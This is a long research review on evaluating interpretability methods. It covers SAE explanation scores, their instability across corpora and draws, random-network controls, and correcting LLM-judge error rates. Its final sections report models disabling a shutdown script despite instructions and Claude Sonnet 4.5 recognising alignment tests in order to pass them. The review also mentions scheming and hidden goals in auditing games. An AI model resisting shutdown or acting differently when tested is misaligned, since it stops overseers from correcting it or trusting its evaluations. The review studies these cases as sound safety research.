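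The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia doesn't store this, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code, without knowing for certain which version had produced the stored runs. The uncertainty affects only the positions of the marks in non-firing examples. If those positions had been drawn at random each time, the centre rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The rule that counts marks is safer evidence, because the stored activations determine how many marks each example had.

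The results do not show that the language models exploited the cues. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 examples in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 firing examples without a mark in the centre, and rejected all 5 non-firing examples that had one. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the scorers relied on the centre token. It is still unknown whether they used the number of marks.

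A cue would be a bigger problem if it changed which latents looked interpretable. To test this, Chen compared simulation scores for 49 latents on the stored windows and on ordinary passages cut at random places. The average score was 0.478 on the stored windows and 0.331 on the ordinary passages, although the two sets also differed in passage length and in the share of examples on which the latent fired. The latents ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and a test planned in advance didn't show that the cue had reordered them. The test could have missed a modest effect, since it covered only one scorer and one SAE and, on artificial data, detected an effect only when the cue dominated the scores.

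The scorer in that comparison was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The study reports that Jev did better than GPT-4's published predictions. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, and used the public interface. TypeSafe AI doesn't disclose Jev's training data, which might include OpenAI's public data. Chen points out that most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from picking the right passages rather than the right tokens. The results for the explanation-free rules don't involve Jev.

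When a rule beats a language model on these tests, the result therefore shows that a fuzzing score of 0.84 on such data is, by itself, weak evidence for an explanation. It doesn't show that the explanations are bad or that the scorer ignored them. Even a scorer that agreed with human readers on every example wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how the examples were built.

### A steady average over unsteady latents

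Researchers often compare explanation scores from different papers, which may have used different texts, explainers and samples. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored latents from two models, Pythia 160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus, which was either a general mixture called the Pile, cleaned web text called C4, Wikipedia or computer code
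- the draw, meaning which 10 of the latent's 100 strongest passages the explainer saw
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, by testing three paraphrases of each explanation

For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures with everything else fixed. In every test on both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

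To measure whether a latent keeps its score when one of these choices changes, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance in scores between latents, and W is the variance in the same latent's score across conditions. A value near 1 means that scores reflect differences between latents that persist across conditions. A value near 0 means that a latent's score in one condition barely predicts its score in another. The table gives the value for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

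| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Paraphrasing an explanation barely changes its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but it does change its fuzzing score. All three scores depend strongly on the corpus and on which examples are sampled from it.

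Averaging over latents hid most of this variation. Across the four corpora, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, although the scores of individual latents had an ICC of only 0.15. For example, if three latents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with one draw and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 with the next, the average is 0.6 both times, even though the latent that scored highest on the first draw scores lowest on the second. The average is steadier with more latents. If each latent's score varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 250 latents has a standard deviation of 0.2/√250, or about 0.013. This helps explain why the automated-interpretability score in the SAEBench audit hardly changed from one seed to the next.

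The instability matters most to someone who wants to pick particular latents, for example to steer a model or trace a circuit. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best latents under simulation on the Pile with the ten best on C4. The overlap was smaller than the 0.4 latents that two random sets of 10 from a pool of 250 would share on average. Paraphrasing, however, left the top ten for detection and simulation on Apertus almost unchanged.

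Some of this variation may have causes other than flawed scoring. A latent that fires on programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on code, and the BERT neurons mentioned earlier also showed different patterns in different datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the Pile and C4 are both general text, so specialisation can't easily explain the disagreement between scores on the two. A new draw also produces a new explanation, which may actually be better or worse than the last. But by automatic measures of text similarity, the explanations stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

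Another likely cause is the small number of examples, since their detection test used at most 10 firing and 10 non-firing passages per latent. For a scorer that is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 20 examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.09, so the test can't reliably distinguish a latent at 0.75 from one at 0.85. A low ICC can also mean that the latents were about equally interpretable, since B is then small.

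The comparison with architecture needs similar caution, because the three SAE designs may be close in quality. The estimates are also approximate, since the experiments didn't test every combination of choices. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and used one layer of each model. The simulation prompt printed in their appendix asks for one number per passage, not one per token, so those results may not apply to the usual version of the test. Still, these limitations don't make scores from different papers comparable. Changing the corpus raised the average simulation score on Pythia from 0.567 to 0.705, and averaging over more latents doesn't remove a shift that affects all of them.

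An ordinary average also gives every latent the same weight. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with thousands of latents each, and found that the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest, so an SAE can have a high average score even when the latents that contribute most are poorly explained.

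### Good explanations of untrained networks

Chen and van der Ben and colleagues ask whether a score reliably measures the explanation. Even a reliable score may not show that the SAE found anything the network had learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

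The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several random versions of each. The first version was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread as the trained weights, and the third was the same except that it kept the trained vectors for the input tokens. A control that ought to fail used the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same vector twice. SAEs were then trained on each version, and Llama 3.1 70B explained and tested 100 latents per SAE.

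In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control with noise inputs scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits an earlier Anthropic finding that explanation scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

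The random networks have no knowledge of language, but they still produce similar activations each time the same word appears. If a latent fires only on the token "cat", an explainer can describe it correctly and a scorer can predict its activations well. The high score is accurate, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned in training.

Such structure can survive random weights. If the input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, it can be written as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They did not determine which effect explains the results on language models.

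The trained networks did differ from the random ones in a way that the scores missed. To show this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents there stand for more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy alone is no measure of quality, because the control with noise inputs also had high entropy. But it shows that the two kinds of SAE had found different things, and Heap and colleagues are careful not to claim that SAEs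 learn nothing from trained models.

Another way to run this check is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of restricted SAE. The first freezes its output directions at their random starting values, the second freezes the weights that determine when each latent fires at theirs, and the third trains its output directions but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the paper's main comparison, these baselines had an explanation score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, though that result comes from a single run.

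The paper fairly concludes that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but its baselines are less random than they sound. An SAE with frozen output directions can still learn when each latent should fire, which is all that an explanation score measures, as the SAEBench audit showed. The third baseline also has ample room to learn a real feature, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The audit's SAE with entirely random weights did score lower. A random SAE on a trained network is also a different control from a trained SAE on a random network, since the first tests what the SAE learned and the second tests what the network learned.

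Some methods do pass a random-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts directly in the entries of the activation vector, without an SAE. The method's average score was 0.801 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.608 on the same architecture with random weights, with a similar gap for two other models. These aren't explanation scores, so they can't be compared with those of Heap and colleagues.

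### What to report beside a score

The easiest precaution is to run the best explanation-free rule on the same examples as the scorer and report both scores. If the rule scores higher, the test data needs rebuilding. Chen first tried joining four stored windows into one passage, but the peaks moved to the centres of the four pieces. Cutting passages from ordinary text at random offsets worked better. On those passages, predicting firing at the centre had a correlation of 0.003 with the true activations. The activations also have to come from a run with the usual marker at the start of the text. Without it, Chen's recomputed values had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones, because of the extreme first-token activations described earlier.

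For fuzzing, a bound gives the rule to follow. If a scorer looks only at the marks, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + D)

where D is the total variation distance between the marks on firing and non-firing examples, which runs from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never coincide. For instance, suppose that half of the firing examples have one mark and half have two, while half of the non-firing examples have two and half have three. D is then 0.5, and the best rule based on counting gets 0.75. Copying the marks of a random firing example onto each non-firing one would bring D to 0 and any such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but hasn't built a test set with it.

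Shuffling explanations between latents checks whether the scorer uses them. On the passages cut at random, Jev's simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the scores were 0.194 and 0.019. In a detection test on the stored windows, shown without marks, Jev's score fell from 0.803 to 0.504, almost exactly chance. So language models can use explanations, and the Llama result means that this conclusion doesn't depend on a commercial product.

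Shuffling explanations doesn't detect the problem with random networks, however. If a latent in an untrained network fires on "cat" and its explanation is "the word cat", giving it another latent's explanation will lower the score just as it would in a trained network. Only a comparison with a random network shows how much of a score is possible when the network has learned nothing. That control takes more work because it requires training a second SAE and explaining its latents.

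If a trained network scores 0.84 and a random one 0.80, a single draw can't establish whether the 0.04 gap is real. Repeating the test with several draws shows which differences are larger than the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap between the top-ranked latents of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose examples, the number of draws and the explainer.

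Retraining the SAE with another seed adds a separate check. On the random GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, latents got high detection scores but didn't recur from one SAE to the next, which is a reason to report recurrence as well as the score. Standard SAE metrics such as reconstruction and sparsity may not help much. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that in image models they correlated neither with an explanation score nor with one another.

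These controls all concern when a latent fires, not what it does to the model's output. Van der Ben and colleagues see explanation scores and interventions as complementary, because scores can cover millions of latents, which interventions currently can't do.

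## Errors of language-model judges and how to correct for them

A language-model judge makes judgements that researchers can't check against recorded data, such as whether steered text sounds more extraverted, whether an auditor's guess describes a hidden behaviour, or whether the passages that activate a latent have anything in common. Its errors go unnoticed unless somebody grades the same output again. A scorer that predicts where a latent fires is easier to check, because researchers can compare its predictions with the recorded activations. A scorer's mistakes also usually lower the score of the explanation being tested, while a judge that accepts too much makes a method look better than it is.

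Grading more outputs doesn't correct a judge's bias. A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of failures will accept about 30 of 100 failures and about 3,000 of 10,000, so a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise.

### One judge and three psychologists

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for SAE latents that control personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model. They took pairs of sentences describing opposite reactions to the same situation, such as comforting a friend after a break-up or giving only practical advice, and picked out latents that fired much more often on one kind of reaction than the other. These latents don't always affect what the model writes. One fired on 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others, but the model wrote that it would "remain calm and focused" however strongly they steered with it.

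They therefore steered the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answered questions such as how it would behave if someone needed help. A judge, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, read the answers and accepted the candidate if the answers were coherent and clearly shifted along the trait. To check the judge, three psychologists independently reviewed 723 candidates and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge accepted 286 candidates and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The judge therefore accepted 183 candidates that the psychologists rejected, and missed 35 that they accepted.

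| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Judge rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

If we treat the psychologists' verdicts as correct, the table gives three rates:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of valid candidates that the judge accepted: 103/138, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of accepted candidates that were valid: 103/286, or 36%.
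- Specificity is the share of invalid candidates that the judge rejected: 402/585, or 69%.

Zhang and colleagues report the first figure and conclude that language models are effective auxiliary tools, though people remain essential for precision. That conclusion is fair but incomplete. Nearly two-thirds of the candidates the judge accepted were wrong, even though it was prompted to reject a candidate when unsure. Its verdicts matched the psychologists' on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70%, whereas rejecting every candidate would have matched theirs on 81%.

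The judge was still useful as a filter. Reading only the 286 candidates it kept would save 60% of the work and find 103 valid ones, whereas 286 candidates picked at random would contain about 55. It would also miss the 35 valid candidates that the judge rejected. In the final procedure, a psychologist audits the judge's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

### Correcting an observed rate

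A judge accepts two kinds of output, the successes it recognises and the failures it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 723 candidates, the observed rate is 286/723, or 39.6%. The corrected rate is (0.396 + 0.687 − 1)/(0.746 + 0.687 − 1), or 19.1%, which necessarily matches the psychologists' 138 out of 723 because the error rates came from the same candidates.

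The correction is useful for output that nobody has checked. Suppose the same judge accepts 350 of 1,000 new candidates. The corrected rate is (0.350 + 0.687 − 1)/0.434, or about 8.6%. This is far below the observed 35% because the judge would accept about 313 of 1,000 candidates even if none were valid. Precision falls from 36% to about 18% because a larger share of the candidates are failures. Researchers can therefore reuse sensitivity and specificity on a new set more safely than precision, if the new outputs are of a similar kind.

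The corrected rate also needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. If the judge graded n outputs, and people had earlier labelled n₁ valid and n₀ invalid ones to measure its error rates, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + t²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − t)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. In the example, n is 1,000, n₁ is 138 and n₀ is 585, which gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0, once we cut off impossible negative values, to about 19%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 32% to 38% and miss the corrected estimate entirely.

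Having the judge grade a million more candidates would reduce the standard error only to 4.1 points, because the remaining error comes from the limited number of human labels. Those labels must include outputs that the judge rejected, since checking only accepted outputs gives the judge's precision but not its sensitivity.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Before their discussion, the psychologists' agreement averaged 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The corrected figure therefore estimates the rate this panel would have accepted.

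### How a ranking can reverse

If a judge has the same error rates in two conditions and is better than chance, it will shrink the difference between them but preserve their order. The order can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose that steering method A succeeds on 30% of prompts and method B on 20%, and the judge is worse at rejecting B's failures:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
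| True success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Observed rate | 29.5% | 39% |
| Corrected with the method's own specificity | 30% | 20% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 80% | 17.3% | 34.5% |

Suppose method A answers 30% of questions correctly and method B answers 20% correctly. The judge accepts 75% of correct answers from either method, but it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. It therefore accepts 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 29.5% of A's answers and 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 39% of B's, so the worse method appears better by almost 10 points. Correcting both scores with error rates pooled across the methods widens this gap. Researchers who compare methods therefore need human labels for answers from each method, so that they can estimate the judge's error rates separately.

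In interpretability experiments, a judge may make more errors on one method's outputs than on another's. One steering method may fail by producing fluent text that mentions the target concept without expressing it, while another fails by producing obvious nonsense. A tool that leads an auditor to make broad guesses gives the judge more chances to accept one that only roughly fits. Hiding the method's name from the judge doesn't remove these differences, because they come from the text being judged.

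### What agreement with a judge shows

Papers validate their judges in different ways, and similar numbers can mean different things. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of a latent and had it predict which of 15 passages would activate that latent. They call the model a judge, although it does a scorer's task. Three people wrote their own explanations for 30 latents and then did the same task. On average, their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74. For one person, the figures were 96.7% and 0.63.

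These figures are compatible because the match rate counts individual predictions, 450 per person, while the correlation compares the scores of whole latents. Suppose a person makes no mistakes on 15 latents and two mistakes on each of the other 15. The model makes the same predictions, except for one extra mistake on six latents in the first group and one fewer on six in the second. They match on 438 of 450 predictions, or 97.3%, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.77.

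If the person had made eight mistakes instead of two on each latent in the second group, the correlation would be 0.99 with the same 12 differences. When most latents score near the top, a single prediction can change their order. A high match rate therefore supports using the model to estimate an average, but the correlation matters more for picking the best latents.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5. The two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 for each of five SAE designs, and both models ranked the designs in the same order. But GPT-5-mini's average scores for the top three designs were within 0.005 of each other. If each average rests on 128 latents with 15 predictions each, its standard error is about 0.006 even when we treat all the predictions as independent, so the models' agreement is little evidence that the order of those three designs is correct.

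*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) checks its language-model judges mainly by measuring how well they agree. The paper studies SAEs that save storage by restricting each latent's direction to a few entries of the activation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o saw the 15 passages that most strongly activated each latent and rated from 1 to 5 how well the passages fitted a single theme. Neither model was told which SAE the latent came from. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74.

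The average rating was 3.59 for a standard SAE, 3.72 for one that used 200 of 512 entries, and 2.83 for one that used 7. Mendoza-Smith calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 25 latents from each SAE. The intervals for the first two, 3.21 to 3.96 and 3.34 to 4.06, mostly overlap. They show how much the averages depend on the choice of latents but leave out any error that the judges share. If two judges both mistake repeated words for a common theme, they will agree and still be wrong. Each judge rated every latent three times, but at a setting that makes its answers nearly deterministic, so the repeats did little to reduce error.

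Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared a judge with a rule that needs no language model. The rule uses a latent's weights to find the ten tokens it promotes most. It calls the latent semantic if those tokens resemble one another, as "ice", "frozen" and "chilled" do, and if the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A similar rule covers the input tokens a latent responds to. Llama 3 70B, which didn't see the rule's verdicts, agreed with them at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83. This kappa is

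κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The sample contained equal numbers of latents that passed and failed the rule, so chance agreement was 50%, and a kappa of 0.83 means the judge and the rule agreed on about 91.5% of latents. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents pass the output-token rule. If 2% passed, and the judge still agreed with the rule on 91.5% of passing latents and 91.5% of failing ones, kappa would fall to about 0.28. A balanced sample is an efficient way to measure error rates, but its kappa doesn't apply to a layer where passing or failing latents are rare.

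The same formula gives a kappa of 0.31 for the judge and the psychologists in the personality study. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than any of these summaries because they show which mistakes the judge makes and can be used to correct for them.

### The answer format

A judge's verdict can also depend on the format in which it is asked to answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A researcher who counted ratings of 3 or more as "similar" would get opposite results from the two formats, though the answers don't flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the midpoint of the scale.

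To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced which attention heads and other components produced the judgements of five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Some components, mostly in the middle and late layers, contributed in both formats, while others near the end of the model contributed in only one. The researchers propose that the shared components compute the judgement and that the format-specific ones sometimes distort it when converting it into an answer.

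They tested this by saving the shared components' activations while a model processed a prompt with the top rating, then inserting them into a run where the model would normally answer "No". In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the answer to the positive one in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. Across all the models, it changed more than half of the answers in only 7 of the 24 model-task combinations with results, and five of those were in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers think the format-specific components in the other models respond to a narrower range of inputs. They acknowledge that the shared activations might depend on the format, but doubt it because of steering experiments on the same components. Their explanation is convincing for Qwen2.5 7B but remains unsettled for the other models.

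Researchers should choose an answer format before they measure a judge's error rates, and then keep it. The personality study asked for a 1 or a 0, and Mendoza-Smith asked for a rating from 1 to 5, so error rates from one wouldn't apply to the other. The wording of the question also matters. In the storage study, the judges named a concept for 84% of the latents in the most compressed SAE, but on average rated the coherence of those latents below the midpoint.

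Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one, recovers some of the detail lost when it answers with a single rating. If it assigns 45% to a rating of 3, 40% to 4 and 15% to 5, it will usually answer 3, but the weighted average is 3.7. Feldhus and colleagues found that, for restaurant and shop reviews with 1 to 5 stars, this average worked better than reading the judgement from the model's activations. On small sets of preference data, the activations gave better ratings than the written answer in four of the five models.

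They also cite earlier work in which judges' relative preferences were often consistent but their absolute ratings were not, and a 2025 test by Calderon, Reichart and Dror for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. Other researchers have found that judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. These errors may well differ between two methods being compared.

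### When one model guesses and another grades

In an auditing game, the judge has an easier task than in the personality study, because it is given the planted behaviour and only has to decide whether a guess describes the same thing. But allowing several guesses gives it more chances to accept a wrong one. If it accepts 3% of wrong guesses and its errors are independent, an agent that makes ten wrong guesses will succeed 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of the time. Real errors are probably less independent, but a judge tested on single guesses could still look far more reliable than it is when an agent gets several.

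Some chains have no known answer at any point. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma 3 models to describe a latent from its direction alone, without seeing any text that activates it:

1. A language model had already written a reference explanation for each latent from the passages that activated it most.
2. A judge rated how clear the pattern in the passages was, how specific the explanation was, and how well the passages supported it. Only pairs with good ratings went into the training and test sets.
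3. Gemma learned to produce the explanation from the latent's direction, using up to 48,000 latents.
4. For latents outside the training set, a judge decided whether Gemma's explanation agreed with the reference.

The best version of the 27-billion-parameter model agreed with the reference for 56.1% of 1,000 latents sampled from the whole dictionary, and for 80.5% of 200 latents from the part that the SAE's training prioritises. Both sets had passed a strict filter, so neither figure applies to an ordinary latent. Meng and colleagues note that agreement with a reference doesn't establish that an explanation is correct.

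Errors at different steps can hide or exaggerate one another. Suppose that the references are right 90% of the time and Gemma's explanations 60% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that they agree only when both are right. They then agree on 54% of latents. A judge that recognises agreement and disagreement correctly 90% of the time would report agreement on 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1, or 53%, which understates Gemma's accuracy of 60%.

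But the mistakes may not be independent, because Gemma learned from the same kind of explanations as the references. If it learned the explainer's habitual mistakes, agreement would rise without accuracy improving. Correcting for the final judge's error rates wouldn't reveal this, since the correction only recovers the true rate of agreement with the references. To find out how often the explanations are right, people would have to compare a sample of them with the latents' activations.

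In the personality study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking wrote the sentence pairs used to identify the candidates and later judged the steered answers, so its idea of extraversion influenced the experiment twice. The psychologists' review was valuable partly because it added a judgment that didn't come from Qwen.

### What a judged result supports

Researchers can use a judge to estimate how often a method works, with an interval, if they have measured the judge's error rates in every condition. Without those measurements, the judge can still help people decide which outputs to read first, and a large enough difference between conditions can be informative. The judge's errors alone can't explain an observed gap larger than the biggest plausible difference in its sensitivity or specificity between the conditions.

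In AuditBench, for example, text completion raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, while interpretability tools raised it by 6.7 points on the group of models where they helped most. If the judge's error rates differed by at most 10 percentage points between conditions, this difference could account for the 6.7-point gain but not the 22.5-point gain. Sampling noise needs a separate check.

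Researchers can avoid judge errors when the claim implies something they can count. Zhang and colleagues chose one latent for each personality trait and gave the steered model a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The score is the share of valid answers that express the trait. Steering with the extraversion latent raised the score from 0.446 to 0.661 in one direction and lowered it to 0.397 in the other. Steering with the openness latent moved the score only from 0.521 to 0.544 or 0.516, while steering with a difference of average activations moved it to 0.614 or 0.352. A judge's yes-or-no verdict would not have shown how weak the openness latent was.

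The questionnaire also showed a failure that a careless judge might have counted as a success. Steering towards neuroticism with the difference of averages scored 0.929, but only 14% of the answers were valid. In one case, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do.

A measured outcome can be noisy too. The same study tested the steered models on social skills and reported changes consistent with human psychology. Its scores for organisational skill are all multiples of 1/11, so that part of the test probably had 11 questions. Steering the agreeableness latent from one extreme to the other appeared to lower this skill from 0.636 to 0.455, which would be a difference of two questions.

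Liu and Deng directly tested whether latents promote certain tokens. They set each latent to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the latent's top token. Across 16 sets of tests, removing a semantic latent had a larger effect than removing a comparable non-semantic one in 88–100% of pairs. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This shows that the latents affect those tokens, but the claim that the tokens form a meaningful group still depends on the rule and the judge.

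CHIVE similarly tests an explanation by measuring the effect of an edit, although a language model still has to check each response for the behaviour. Whether a response shows the behaviour is a narrower question than whether the explanation is good, and people can verify the answers quickly. For other claims, there is no obvious count to replace the judge. For example, when the planted behaviour is flattery, a judge still has to decide whether "avoids disagreeing with the user" is a correct guess.

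## Arguments over which setup to choose

Every choice in an interpretability experiment, from the network to the scoring, trades realism against ease or certainty, and researchers disagree about which trades to make. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now aims to use whatever methods work to help achieve a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

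Nanda had already changed his view of interpretability by July 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had once thought it had a small chance of enormous success, but now thought it had a good chance of moderate success.

### Simple methods, realistic settings

AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test a tool on it. The DeepMind team therefore starts from an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then looks for a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make them more confident of reaching the goal.

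This approach grew out of the team's disappointment with SAEs. In early 2024, the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. It found designs with lower error, but none could reconstruct activations perfectly, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs for specific tasks, as in the probing experiments described earlier. It still values them as a way to discover things nobody thought to look for, and Google DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope collection three weeks after the post.

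The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought first, and developing something new only when these fail. Simple methods give answers sooner, leave fewer places for bugs, and are more likely to be practical in a commercial product.

For open-ended exploration, however, it suggests settings that resemble future systems, such as models that reason at length and real cases of deception or cheating in deployed models. It leaves out toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Projects in these settings can still be worthwhile, but the team expects them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. One of the team's own example proxy tasks is to find the hidden goal of a model organism.

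"Simple" can therefore describe either the model or the method. In his earlier work on modular addition, Nanda exhaustively analyzed a very simple network. Researchers who take the pragmatic approach prefer to study a large commercial model with a method that takes an afternoon.

### A model that avoided shutdown

The team's clearest example of a simple method comes from an experiment in which a model solves maths problems on a computer. The model learns that if it requests the next problem, the computer will shut down before the model has finished them all. Models sometimes disable the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation.

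To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, the researchers read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

The result is good evidence that the conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in Gemini, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed, since a model with a slight preference for staying on might also obey a clear order. The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team suspects that models trained for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it can't check because the models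 are closed.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind argues that if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two cases call for very different responses. To find out, they need enough evidence about that one incident, which is much less than a proof that the model is safe. The team thinks interpretability is good at qualitative insights but bad at complete or precise explanations, so it looks for problems where partial understanding is enough.

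### A model that recognised its tests

The second case did require access to activations. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. The team subtracted the difference between them, a single direction, from the model's activations during the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this direction, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared,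 Nanda called the method "incredibly stupid" and said that the field's work on complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing to it.

The 8% figure may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. In the later audit of Claude Opus 4.5, steering with random latents also raised misbehaviour somewhat. The tests are contrived, as the DeepMind team acknowledges, and the model may have been recognising fiction rather than tests. The experiment does establish that Anthropic couldn't take the original 0% at face value.

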